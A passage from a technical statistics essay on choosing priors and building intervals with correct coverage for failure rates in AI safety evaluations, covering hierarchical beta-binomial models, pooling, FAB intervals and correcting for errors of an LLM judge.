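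Meng and Zaslavsky (2002), in *Single Observation Unbiased Priors*, met the same difficulty when trying to correct household counts for people the census had missed. The correction uses a default prior in each of many thousands of city blocks, but users mostly want totals for larger areas. They therefore want analysts to get the same answer whether they estimate each block and add the results or merge the blocks and estimate once. For quantities that add up when areas merge, they prove under mild conditions that only a prior with an unbiased posterior mean can do this. Such priors are almost always improper. For a binomial rate, the only such prior is the Haldane prior, which gives no usable posterior in a category without failures.

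### Many normal means and a sparse table

Berger and colleagues describe two similar failures in their 2015 paper. In the first, an analyst makes one measurement $x_i$ of each of $m$ unknown means $\mu_i$, with normally distributed error of variance 1, and gives every mean a constant prior. Each posterior is normal around $x_i$ with variance 1, which is fine for that mean. The quantity of interest is the average square,

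$$\theta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i^2 .$$

The posterior mean of $\mu_i^2$ is $x_i^2+1$, because the posterior variance adds 1. Measurement error already makes $x_i^2$ larger than $\mu_i^2$ by 1 on average. As $m$ grows, the posterior for $\theta$ therefore concentrates on the true value plus 2. Replacing the constant prior with a proper prior of variance 1,000 changes almost nothing.

The average of the means causes no difficulty in that model, since $x_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mu_i$. Problems arise only with a curved function of the means, such as the square. With failure rates, even the plain average goes wrong.

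A constant prior on $\mu$ puts overwhelming weight on large vectors, because in $m$ dimensions the volume at distance $r$ from the origin grows as $r^{m-1}$. The reference prior for the size of the whole vector, $|\mu|=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_m^2}$, is proportional to $1/|\mu|^{m-1}$, which cancels that growth.

The second failure occurs in a table with 1,000 cells and three observations, two in one cell and one in another. The Jeffreys prior for the cell probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution (the counterpart of the Beta for probabilities that sum to one) with a weight of 1/2 on each cell. It adds half an observation to every cell, or 500 in total, so the two occupied cells have posterior means of 2.5/503 and 1.5/503. Together they get 0.8% of the probability, although they contain every observation. A uniform prior adds a whole observation to each cell and reduces their share to 0.5%.

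Berger and colleagues fix this by lowering the weight on each cell to $1/m$, so that the prior adds one observation in total, whatever the size of the table. The occupied cells then get about 50% and 25%. They chose the weight by searching for a single prior whose posterior for each cell is as close as possible, on average, to the reference posterior for that cell. The numerical optimum was about $0.8/m$ in tables of 10 to 1,000 cells, and they rounded it to $1/m$.

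Dividing one Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior among the suite's 50 categories in the same way gives each a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior. The error in the suite-wide posterior mean then falls to at most 0.2 percentage points, and the upper bound after a clean test drops below 1%. But the upper bound for a single category with five clean responses falls to 0.07%, which is too low for so few responses, as it was with the vague version of the Haldane prior.

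The suite-wide interval also comes out too narrow. When the prior weight is negligible, the posterior variance in a category is $\hat\theta_i(1-\hat\theta_i)/(n+1)$, with $\hat\theta_i=k_i/n$. Over repeated tests this averages

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}{n},$$

where the second factor is the actual sampling variance of $\hat\theta_i$. With five prompts, the posterior variance is two-thirds of what it should be. If the suite has many categories and enough failures for a normal approximation, a 95% interval for $\Theta$ has about 89% coverage. With two prompts per category it has about 74%. Categories that happen to show no failures look almost certain to be safe, so they contribute almost no uncertainty to the average.

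### A separate prior for each test item

Some recent methods for evaluating language models apply independent priors at a finer level, one per test item. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement for Pass@k, a common score that estimates the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. They run a model $N$ times on each of $M$ questions, put a uniform prior on each question's probability of success, and report the posterior mean and standard deviation of the average success probability across questions. For graded answers, they use a Dirichlet prior on the grade probabilities.

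For yes-or-no outcomes, their formula for the posterior mean reduces to

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N+2}+\frac{N}{N+2}\,a,$$

where $a$ is the observed share of successes. The formula works equally well with failures in place of successes. Suppose a safety evaluator applies it to 250 prompts and sees no failures at all. These are the results, using the normal approximation that Hariri and colleagues give for large test sets.

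| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Posterior mean failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33.3% | 30.4% to 36.3% |
| 5 | 1,250 | 14.3% | 12.8% to 15.8% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 4.5% | 4.0% to 5.1% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 1.2% | 1.1% to 1.4% |

On a safety suite with one response per prompt, a model with no observed failures would thus get an estimated failure rate of about one third, with a margin of three percentage points. If the true average rate over those prompts is 1%, coverage is zero in every row, because the interval lies above 1% even with no failures, and any failures would only move it higher.

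Hariri and colleagues note that the first term of the formula vanishes as $N$ grows, and they describe the uniform prior as a "conservative and reproducible starting point". The prior is conservative for an upper bound on a low failure rate, but it is wrong for a two-sided interval when repeats are few. They also note that their formulas hold for any $M$ and $N$ without the central limit theorem. This is true of the posterior mean and variance, but intervals from a correctly calculated posterior can still have no coverage. They cite Bowyer and colleagues for calibration, but that work places a uniform prior on one overall rate, not on each item's rate separately.

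Their main purpose is to rank models, and the method is sound for that. They prove that if every model gets the same number of trials, the formula shifts and shrinks all the scores in the same way, so the ranking is the same as for plain average accuracy. Their simulations used 11 artificial models with average success rates between 23% and 73% on 30 questions, and measured how quickly the estimated ranking approached the true one. The simulations did not measure coverage, and the error is small for success rates in the middle of the range. Even so, with five trials per question, the posterior mean for the weakest of these models would centre on 31% instead of 23%, and its 95% interval would usually miss the true rate.

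The ranking can also fail if models get different numbers of trials. Hariri and colleagues recommend adding trials until the intervals are narrow enough, which could easily produce unequal numbers. If two models both fail 2% of the time, the estimated failure rate would be about 15.7% for a model with 5 responses per prompt and 6.4% for one with 20. On a large suite their intervals would be far apart, and the evaluator would declare the second model safer.

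*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also puts independent Beta priors on the prompts and carries the uncertainty into aggregate scores. The prior can differ between prompts, which would help if the evaluator had good information about each prompt. With a default prior and few responses per prompt, the average has the same error.

### A prior for the average itself

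Since the reference prior depends on the quantity of interest, the natural response is to derive one for $\Theta$. The matching equation gives a candidate. With equal numbers of prompts, the least informative direction has components proportional to

$$\xi_i(\theta)\propto\frac{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}} .$$

The equation holds if $\pi(\theta)\,\xi_i(\theta)$ does not depend on $\theta_i$, for every $i$. This is true of

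$$\pi(\theta)\propto\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)} .$$

*Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial intervals for the difference between two binomial proportions* (Raubenheimer, 2021) gives this prior for the difference between two rates. The same formula applies to their average, because changing a plus to a minus doesn't change the variance of the estimate. The doctoral thesis *Bayesian inference for linear and nonlinear functions of Poisson and binomial rates* (Raubenheimer, 2012) derives the matching prior for a general linear combination of binomial rates, including a suite-wide average. There appears to be no published reference prior for the average of many binomial rates, and no published check of the matching prior's coverage with dozens of categories and a handful of observations in each.

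The matching prior has a serious defect in small tests because its posterior is improper whenever one category has no failures and another has some. Near $\theta_i=0$ the prior behaves like $1/\theta_i$, as the Haldane prior does, and the square root does not cancel this if any other rate is above zero. When failures are rare, a category of five prompts usually has none. Raubenheimer cites an earlier proof that the posterior is proper, but that can hold only if zero counts are excluded. In one of the published comparisons, both rates are 10% and each group has 10 observations, so at least one group has no failures in 58% of samples. The reported coverage of 98.8% must therefore depend on how the calculation handled the infinite integrals.

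The difference between two rates is also an easy test of independent priors. Both posterior means move towards 50%, so much of the error cancels in the subtraction, whereas the errors accumulate in a sum over 50 categories. In Raubenheimer's comparison, with 10 observations per group, the Jeffreys prior had 94.5% coverage on average, against 94.8% for the matching prior.

When failures are rare in every category, there is a cleaner solution. The count in category $i$ is then approximately Poisson with mean $n\theta_i$. Instead of 50 separate rates, take as unknowns the sum $\Lambda=\sum_i\theta_i$ and each category's share of that sum. The total count $S$ is Poisson with mean $n\Lambda$, and given $S$, the way the failures divide among the categories depends only on the shares. The Fisher information separates in the way that gives every parameter the same reference prior, so the prior for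 $\Lambda$ is proportional to $\Lambda^{-1/2}$, multiplied by a proper prior on the shares. The posterior is

$$\pi(\Lambda\mid S)\propto\Lambda^{S-1/2}e^{-n\Lambda} .$$

This is the Jeffreys analysis of a single pooled test. After 250 clean prompts, the 95% upper bound on $\Theta=\Lambda/50$ is 0.77%, compared with 10.9% from independent priors on the categories. It also has the Jeffreys bound's dip in coverage after a clean test. A uniform prior on $\Lambda$ would give 1.2% and avoid most of that dip. *Bayesian Estimation for Linear Functions of Poisson Rates* (Raubenheimer and Van der Merwe, 2014) derives matching priors for this kind of problem.

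Pooling does not require the categories to have equal rates. With five prompts in each, the variance of the total count is $5\sum_i\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$, which never exceeds the binomial variance $250\,\Theta(1-\Theta)$. Unequal rates make the total less variable, so a pooled interval will tend to be too wide. This holds only if the suite-wide rate weights each category by its share of the prompts.

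An evaluator could therefore report pooled results for the suite and independent results for the categories, and defend each as an answer to its own question, but the two sets of results would contradict each other. After a clean test, the independent analyses would give each of the 50 categories a posterior mean of 8.3%, while the pooled analysis would give their average a posterior mean of 0.2%. Avoiding this contradiction requires a joint prior that relates the category rates, so that clean results in 49 categories can lower the estimate for the fiftieth. For the normal means, Berger and colleagues recommend drawing all the means from a common distribution with an unknown spread, and putting the reference prior on that spread.

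## Hierarchical models with a reference prior on the shared parameters

A hierarchical model links the category rates by drawing them all from the Beta$(d\mu,\,d(1-\mu))$ distribution introduced earlier, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $d$, and learns about that distribution from the whole suite. If $\mu$ and $d$ are given, a category with $k$ failures in $n$ prompts has the posterior mean

$$\frac{n}{n+d}\cdot\frac{k}{n}+\frac{d}{n+d}\cdot\mu .$$

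The weight on $\mu$ is the shrinkage factor. With five prompts it is 1/6 if $d=1$ and 80% if $d=20$.

The independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors are the special case $\mu=\tfrac12$ and $d=1$. The hierarchical model shrinks the category estimates towards a mean estimated from the suite instead of towards 50%. This removes most of the error in the suite-wide rate, but only if the evaluator has a sensible prior for $\mu$ and $d$.

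### The beta-binomial likelihood

Integrating a category's rate out of the model gives the beta-binomial distribution for its count:

$$P(k\mid\mu,d)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B\bigl(k+d\mu,\;n-k+d(1-\mu)\bigr)}{B\bigl(d\mu,\;d(1-\mu)\bigr)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The likelihood for the suite is the product of 50 such terms. If the labels are correct, it has two unknowns instead of 50.

Two prompts from the same category have correlated outcomes, with correlation $\rho=1/(d+1)$. When $d$ is very large, $\rho$ is near zero, all the categories have the same rate, and the count is binomial. When $d$ is near zero, $\rho$ is near one, and a share $\mu$ of the categories fails on every prompt while the rest never fail.

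### A reference prior for the shared parameters

Berger and colleagues give a general method, which they trace to advice from the statistician I. J. Good. The analyst chooses a family of proper priors for the detailed parameters, integrates those parameters out, and finds the reference prior for the remaining unknowns.

Their example with many normal means shows why this works. Each mean $\mu_i$ is measured once with error variance 1, and the means now come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Integrating them out makes each measurement $x_i$ normal with variance $1+\tau^2$. The Fisher information for $\tau^2$ is proportional to $1/(1+\tau^2)^2$, so the reference prior is $1/(1+\tau^2)$.

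With a constant prior on each mean, the posterior for the average of $\mu_i^2$ settled on the true value plus 2. Call the true average $\theta$. The average of $x_i^2$ approaches $\theta+1$ as measurements accumulate, so the estimate of $\tau^2$ approaches $\theta$. Each mean then has a posterior centred on $wx_i$ with variance $w$, where $w=\theta/(1+\theta)$. The posterior average of $\mu_i^2$ is therefore close to

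$$w^2(1+\theta)+w=\theta .$$

The error is gone, even if the true means do not follow a normal distribution.

Berger and colleagues apply the same recipe to a sparse table with $m$ cells and $n$ observations, where a Dirichlet prior puts weight $a$ on every cell. For large sparse tables, the reference prior for $a$ is approximately

$$\pi(a)=\frac{n}{2m}\;a^{-1/2}\left(a+\frac nm\right)^{-3/2}.$$

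Under this prior, the median of $ma$, the total number of pseudo-observations added, is $n/3$. In the table with 1,000 cells and three observations, that median is one, whereas the Jeffreys prior added 500. The posterior for $a$ in such a table depends on the counts only through the number of occupied cells.

The prior is proper, which Berger and colleagues call a surprise. It has to be, because the likelihood levels off above zero as $a$ grows, and only the prior can limit the weight of very large values. Berger and colleagues warn against choosing the $a$ that maximises the likelihood, since the maximum may not exist. For example, if every observation falls in a different cell, the likelihood keeps rising with $a$.

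For failure rates, the calculation is simplest with two prompts per category. The three possible counts have probabilities

$$P(0)=(1-\mu)^2+\rho\mu(1-\mu),\quad P(1)=2(1-\rho)\mu(1-\mu),\quad P(2)=\mu^2+\rho\mu(1-\mu).$$

For a fixed $\mu$, the Fisher information about $\rho$ is

$$\mu^2(1-\mu)^2\left[\frac1{P(0)}+\frac4{P(1)}+\frac1{P(2)}\right].$$

It is finite at $\rho=0$ and grows like $1/(1-\rho)$ near $\rho=1$. Its square root therefore has a finite integral, so the reference prior for $\rho$ given $\mu$ is proper. In terms of $d$, it behaves like $1/\sqrt d$ near zero and like $1/d^2$ for large $d$, as the approximate prior for the sparse table does. If failures are rare and $\mu$ is the quantity of interest, the joint reference prior is approximately

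$$\pi(\mu,\rho)\propto\mu^{-1/2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)}} .$$

With one prompt per category, the count has the same distribution for every $d$, so the suite gives no information about $d$ at all.

No published study appears to have measured the coverage of such a prior in suites with dozens of categories and a handful of prompts in each. The closest result concerns a different model, the multivariate Ewens distribution, which describes how a sample divides into species and also has a concentration parameter. *Default Bayesian Analysis for the Multivariate Ewens Distribution* (2012) reports that intervals for this parameter had close to the stated coverage in simulations under the Jeffreys prior. A spread-out Gamma prior gave narrower intervals that tended to cover less often. This supports deriving the prior from the integrated likelihood, but the simulations did not test intervals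 for an average rate or a group's rate.

Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016), in *Rgbp*, offer software with a different default for the beta-binomial model, which puts flat priors on the log-odds of $\mu$ and on $1/d$. They chose these priors by analogy with normal models, where a flat prior on the between-group variance is known to give group intervals good coverage. The analogy doesn't hold for counts with few failures, because the posterior may not exist.

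### When the posterior is improper

Tak and Morris (2015), in *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model*, work out which datasets give a proper posterior. Propriety depends on the number of mixed categories, those with at least one failure and at least one success. The integral over $d$ can become infinite in two places.

As $d$ grows, the likelihood levels off at its binomial value, so the posterior can be proper only if the prior has a finite integral over large $d$, whatever the data. The prior $1/d$ has an infinite integral there and never gives a proper posterior. It is the counterpart of the $1/\tau^2$ prior for normal group means, which also gives an improper posterior. Tak and Morris found two published analyses, from 1989 and 1996, that used the $1/d$ prior.

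As $d$ approaches zero, each category's failure rate approaches 0 or 1, so a mixed result, with both failures and successes in one category, becomes impossible. Near zero, each mixed category multiplies the likelihood by a factor proportional to $d$. A prior of the form $1/d^{\,u+1}$, with $u$ above zero, has infinite weight near zero, and the posterior is proper only if more than $u$ categories are mixed, which gives enough factors of $d$ to offset that weight. The software's flat prior on $1/d$ has $u=1$, so it needs at least two mixed categories.

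Tak and Morris require at least $u+1$ mixed categories, which is equivalent when $u$ is a whole number but not when $u=\tfrac12$. They therefore say that a textbook by Gelman and colleagues is wrong to require only one mixed category for the prior $1/d^{1.5}$. The textbook's condition is correct because the integral of $1/\sqrt d$ near zero is finite, whereas Tak and Morris treat it as infinite.

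If no category is mixed, every improper prior on $d$ gives an improper posterior. Even with a proper prior on $d$, the posterior is improper after a test with no failures if the log-odds of $\mu$ has a flat prior. This flat prior is the Haldane prior on $\mu$, which gives a proper posterior only if there are some failures. The reference prior above avoids both problems because it is proper in $\rho$ and behaves like $\mu^{-1/2}$ near $\mu = 0$.

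These conditions often fail in safety tests. If every category in the 50-by-5 suite has a true failure rate of 1%, 29% of tests produce fewer than two mixed categories, and this rises to 65% if the rate is 0.5%. In all these cases the flat prior on $1/d$ gives no usable answer.

This also makes it hard to define coverage for the method. Tak and Morris suggest that simulations could evaluate only the datasets that give a proper posterior. When failure rates are low, that would exclude the tests with no failures, where the upper bound is most likely to be too low.

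### No failures in 50 categories

Suppose the model passes all 250 prompts. The probability of this result is

$$\left[\prod_{j=0}^{4}\left(1-\frac{d\mu}{d+j}\right)\right]^{50}\approx\exp\left(-50\,\mu\sum_{j=0}^{4}\frac{d}{d+j}\right),$$

where the approximation holds for small $\mu$. A test of $N$ independent prompts would have a probability of about $e^{-N\mu}$ of coming out clean. The suite therefore gives as much information about $\mu$ as

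$$N=50\left(1+\frac{d}{d+1}+\frac{d}{d+2}+\frac{d}{d+3}+\frac{d}{d+4}\right)$$

independent prompts. When $d=1$, the bracket is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15=2.28$, and $N$ is 114.

The table gives the value of $\mu$ at which a clean test would have a 5% probability if $d$ were known. A uniform prior on $\mu$ gives nearly the same bounds. The last column gives the estimate of the suite-wide rate $\Theta$ under that prior.

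| Concentration $d$ | Equivalent independent prompts | 95% upper bound on $\mu$ | Posterior mean of $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 250 | 1.2% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 211 | 1.4% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 114 | 2.6% | 0.14% |
| Near zero | 50 | 5.8% | near 0% |

The bound on $\mu$ varies by a factor of almost five, and a clean test does little to narrow the range. If $\mu$ is zero, a clean test is certain for every value of $d$, so the likelihood maximized over $\mu$ does not depend on $d$. With a prior on $\mu$ proportional to $\mu^{-1/2}$, the likelihood averaged over $\mu$ is only $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times as high at the smallest $d$ as at the largest. The posterior for $d$ therefore stays close to the prior.

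The full reference calculation for five prompts has no simple formula, but a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on $\rho$ has the right behaviour near 0 and 1. Combined with the prior $\mu^{-1/2}$, it gives a 95% upper bound on $\mu$ of about 2.4%. This bound lies between those in the table, and its coverage is poor if the truth is near the bottom row. Suppose 2.5% of all possible kinds of attack always work and the others never do. A random selection of 50 kinds then has a 28% chance of including none that work, in which case the 2.4% bound falls below the true rate. Coverage at that rate is therefore at most 72%.

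An evaluator who wants a guarantee for $\mu$ can use an upper bound of 5.8%. A category with failure rate $\theta$ passes five prompts with probability $(1-\theta)^5$, which is never more than $1-\theta$. The chance that 50 independently chosen categories all pass is therefore at most $(1-\mu)^{50}$, whatever distribution the rates follow. This bound requires no prior or Beta distribution, but the 50 categories must be a random sample of the kinds of attack that matter.

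### The suite-wide rate is a different target

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions because $\Theta$ describes the 50 kinds of attack in the suite, while $\mu$ describes the wider population they are assumed to come from, including kinds that nobody tested.

When $d$ is small, five clean responses are strong evidence that a category is entirely safe but weak evidence about untested categories. The bound on $\mu$ therefore rises while the estimate of $\Theta$ falls. Treating a hierarchical model's estimate of $\mu$ as the suite-wide rate will usually overstate the uncertainty about the suite. If $\Theta$ is used to predict the success of new kinds of attack, the uncertainty in that prediction will be understated.

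After a clean test, pooling gives a valid 95% upper bound of 1.2% on $\Theta$, however much the category rates vary. A hierarchical model can report a smaller upper bound, but only by relying on its assumptions about $d$. With $d$ fixed at 1 and a uniform prior on $\mu$, the bound is about 0.7%. If every category had a failure rate of 0.8%, 13% of tests would be clean and this bound would be too low in all of them, so its coverage would be at most 87%.

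### One category can be missed every time

An interval for a single category can be even worse. With $d=1$ and a uniform prior on $\mu$, the model's 95% upper bound for one category's failure rate after a clean suite is below 0.03%, although that category contributed only five prompts. Nearly all the confidence comes from combining the clean results in other categories with the assumption that each category fails either almost always or almost never.

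Large values of $d$ cause the opposite error, because they pull the estimate for a dangerous category towards those for the safe ones. Suppose earlier tests give a $\mu$ of 1% and a $d$ of 20, and a new kind of attack works half the time. Even if the attack succeeds on all five prompts, the posterior for its success rate is Beta(5.2, 19.8), and the two-sided 95% interval ends at about 38%. The interval therefore never contains the true rate of 50%, so its coverage for this category is zero. It can still have 95% coverage averaged over categories drawn from the model's distribution, because such an attack is extremely rare under that distribution.

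Tak and colleagues present a built-in coverage check as the defining feature of their software. The check fixes the shared parameters at their estimated values, draws new category rates from the fitted distribution, simulates counts from those rates, and reruns the analysis. It then records how often the intervals contain the simulated rates. This can reveal errors caused by approximations or by uncertainty about $d$. But it measures average coverage over the fitted distribution and assumes that the two-level model is appropriate. In the example above, almost none of the simulated categories would have a failure rate near 50%, so the problem would barely affect the measured coverage.

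Lei and Si study the same weakness in surveys that estimate a proportion for each of many small areas. In their calculation, described earlier for a single rate, they use a standard normal prior on the log-odds and hold the shared parameters fixed. When the true rate is near zero, coverage rises with more observations but stays below 95%.

Even when its shared parameters are estimated from data, a hierarchical model can move an estimate far from a fairly large local sample. Lei and Si also fitted a hierarchical model to COVID-19 tests from a hospital system and reported results for 12 counties. In one county with 1,027 tests, the adjusted share of positives was 0.2%. The Wilson interval based on the county's own results was 0.1% to 0.8%, but the hierarchical model's 95% credible interval was 0.9% to 1.8%. The intervals do not overlap, and the true rate is unknown.

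### Intervals that borrow strength but keep their coverage

Lei and Si adapt "frequentist, assisted by Bayes" (FAB), a method Yu and Hoff introduced for normal data in 2018. FAB uses information from other groups to determine where an interval should be short, but is designed to keep the coverage correct for every group.

An ordinary 95% interval contains each candidate rate $\theta$ that passes a test against the observed proportion. The test rejects $\theta$ if the observation is in the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of the results expected under $\theta$. The FAB method still rejects a true $\theta$ 5% of the time but divides the 5% differently:

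$$z_{(1-s(\theta))\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\hat\theta-\theta}{\text{standard error}}\;\le\;z_{1-s(\theta)\alpha},$$

where $\alpha=0.05$, $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$, and $s(\theta)$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $s(\theta)=\tfrac12$ gives the ordinary interval. The analyst chooses $s(\theta)$ to minimise the interval's expected length under the prior. The two error probabilities add up to 5% for any $s(\theta)$, so a bad prior makes the interval longer without reducing its coverage.

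That guarantee is exact for normal data but only approximate for proportions, because counts are discrete and cannot go below zero. Near zero, the optimisation also tends to produce ranges that extend below zero, because it does not penalise impossible values. Lei and Si add a penalty to discourage this, and recommend the penalised version of the Wilson interval when rates are far from 50%.

The two simulated datasets covered 30 ZIP codes, with about 95 tests in each ZIP code on average and positive rates of 9.4% and 3.2%. The median coverage of the FAB Wilson intervals was above 95%, though two ZIP codes had persistently low coverage. But these intervals were on average about 1.75 times as long as the hierarchical model's credible intervals, and an alternative FAB interval was about twice as long.

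Ordinary Wilson intervals, which use no data from other areas, were about 1.7 times as long as the credible intervals and had almost the same coverage as the FAB Wilson intervals. The FAB method therefore gained essentially nothing in this simulation. It also gained nothing in a county with 39 tests and no positives, where the ordinary and FAB Wilson intervals were both 0% to 9.0% and the credible interval was 0.8% to 1.8%.

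With five prompts, no such method can gain much. After zero failures, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for each category must include all rates up to 45%, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 52%, so moving all the error to one side lowers the limit by seven percentage points. Results from the other 49 categories cannot lower it further unless the evaluator accepts average coverage instead of a guarantee for each category.

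### Priors made for capability benchmarks

Evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute have instead used informative priors on the shared parameters. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, which they recommend even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

They argue that analysts usually know something about how a model will perform, from its predecessors, similar tests or the difficulty of the tasks, so a uniform prior is often hard to defend. They prefer "mildly informative" priors that the data can easily overturn. They accept that this leaves choices to the analyst, but reply that others can criticize a stated prior. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone and sees whether they make sense.

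The paper's first example compares the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two domains, coding and reasoning. The overall log-odds has a standard normal prior plus a small extra term, and the domains vary around it with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1. The estimated accuracies were 47% and 84%. The 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items were easily enough to separate the two estimates despite the narrow prior on $\sigma$.

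These settings would be a poor choice for a safety suite with failure rates near 1%. A rate of 1% has log-odds of $-4.6$, and the prior puts a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 on an overall rate below 1%. The effect on an upper bound is tolerable because the error is on the cautious side. After 250 prompts with no failures, the bound is about 2.0%, compared with 1.2% from pooling under a uniform prior.

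The prior on the spread between categories does more harm. If the typical rate is 1% and $\sigma$ is 0.1, 95% of the categories have rates between 0.8% and 1.2%. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds on all five of its prompts while the other 245 prompts produce no failures. The model estimates a failure rate of only about 3% for that category. The five failures mostly raise the estimated rate for the whole suite, because the prior makes a large difference between categories extremely improbable. Five prompts are too few to overcome such a prior, though thousands of items per domain can.

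A prior predictive check would reveal the first of these problems, because only about one simulated suite in a thousand would have five failures or fewer, while an evaluator of a well-trained model might expect about that many. To find the second problem, the evaluator would also have to check how the simulated failures divide among categories. A more suitable prior might centre the overall log-odds on $-4.6$ with a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts 95% of its weight on rates between 0.05% and 16%, and allow $\sigma$ to be 1 or 2. Even this prior needs supporting evidence, since the X-ray contrast agent example showed that modest beliefs about a predecessor can produce a bound that is far too low.

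Luettgau and colleagues also use a beta-binomial model, for agents attempting the 165 tasks of the GAIA benchmark about ten times each. Most tasks had success rates of either 0 or 1, and the beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial one. Their prior for the concentration was a Gamma distribution with a mean of 10, which gives values below 1 a probability of 9.5%. The result shows that near all-or-nothing behaviour occurs in real AI evaluations, so the bottom row of the table could apply in practice. It does not show how much kinds of attack differ, because the groups here are single tasks.

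Their examples cannot show whether the intervals have the stated coverage, because the true success rates are unknown. For a suite with no failures, the bound on $\mu$ depends largely on the prior on $d$ or $\sigma$, which the test result cannot correct. An evaluator who reports such a bound should therefore show how it changes across several values of $d$, from near zero to very large.

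## Errors made by the judge

The intervals so far assume that every label is correct. In most large evaluations a language model does the labelling, and the judge's two error rates become nuisance parameters. Write $s$ for its true positive rate, also called its sensitivity, and $f$ for its false positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. In this notation, the expected flagged rate given earlier is

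$$p=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the judge flags $0.9\times0.01+0.03\times0.99$, or 3.9%, of responses. A test of 500 prompts produces about 19 flags, of which about 15 are false. The 95% Jeffreys interval for 19 flags in 500 runs from 2.4% to 5.8%, which excludes the true rate. The interval includes 1% only if the judge flags nine responses or fewer, so its coverage is 0.6%. More prompts lower the coverage further, because the interval narrows around 3.9%.

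At low failure rates, the judge's errors push the upper bound up, which is at least cautious. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the point where this bias reverses in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They study judges that mark answers as correct, but the same algebra applies to failures. The two kinds of error cancel when the true failure rate is $f/(f+1-s)$, which is 23% here. Above that rate, missed failures outnumber false alarms. If an attack works 60% of the time, this judge flags 55% of responses, and the Jeffreys upper bound from 500 prompts covers the true rate in less than a third of tests.

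### What the flags cannot reveal

The number of flags depends on $\theta$, $s$ and $f$ only through $p$. Even an unlimited number of prompts would therefore reveal one number, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce it. Statisticians say that $\theta$ is not identified. Suppose the evaluator knows that the flagged rate is 3.87% and that the sensitivity is 90%. The true rate still depends on the specificity:

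| Assumed specificity | Implied true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 2.1% |
| 97% | 1.0% |
| 96.1% | 0% |

Two evaluators could run the same million prompts and still estimate failure rates that differ by a factor of three if one is certain that the judge is 99% accurate and the other is certain that it is 97% accurate.

The methods for building default priors break down here too. The Fisher information matrix for the three unknowns is

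$$\frac{n}{p(1-p)}\,vv^{T},\qquad v=(s-f,\ \theta,\ 1-\theta)^{T},$$

which has rank one. Its determinant is zero everywhere, so Jeffreys' rule gives no prior, and the matching equation needs an inverse that does not exist. The reference prior's imaginary experiment also loses its point, since repeating the test without limit never reveals $\theta$.

An analyst can still put independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors on $\theta$ and $f$, and software will return a proper posterior. If $s$ is known and small rates make $1-\theta$ close to one, the posterior for $\theta$ after an endless test is roughly

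$$\pi(\theta\mid p)\propto\theta^{-1/2}(p-s\theta)^{-1/2},\qquad 0<\theta<p/s .$$

This is another Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, stretched over the range from 0 to 4.3%. It peaks at both ends, where either none or all of the flags are real. The 95% interval runs from 0.007% to 4.29% and never gets any narrower. Because its endpoints settle on fixed values, coverage tends to 100% or 0%, depending on whether the true rate lies between them. It tends to 100% if the true rate is 1%, and to 0% if the judge never raises a false alarm and the true rate is 4.3%.

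### Human labels and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Human labels solve the identification problem. Suppose people find $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ acceptable responses in a calibration set, and the evaluator runs the judge on all of them. The shares that it flags are estimates $\hat s$ and $\hat f$. Solving the first equation for $\theta$ then gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f},$$

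a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often.

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in terms of failures is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

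When failures are rare, uncertainty about specificity matters much more than uncertainty about sensitivity, because the variance of $\hat\theta$ weights the first by $(1-\theta)^2$ and the second by $\theta^2$. In the example, with 100 labelled responses of each kind, uncertainty about specificity accounts for 79% of the variance, the random number of flags for 21%, and uncertainty about sensitivity for 0.03%. For a failure rate of 1%, the standard error of $\hat\theta$ is 2.2 percentage points. An unlimited number of test prompts would only reduce it to 1.9.

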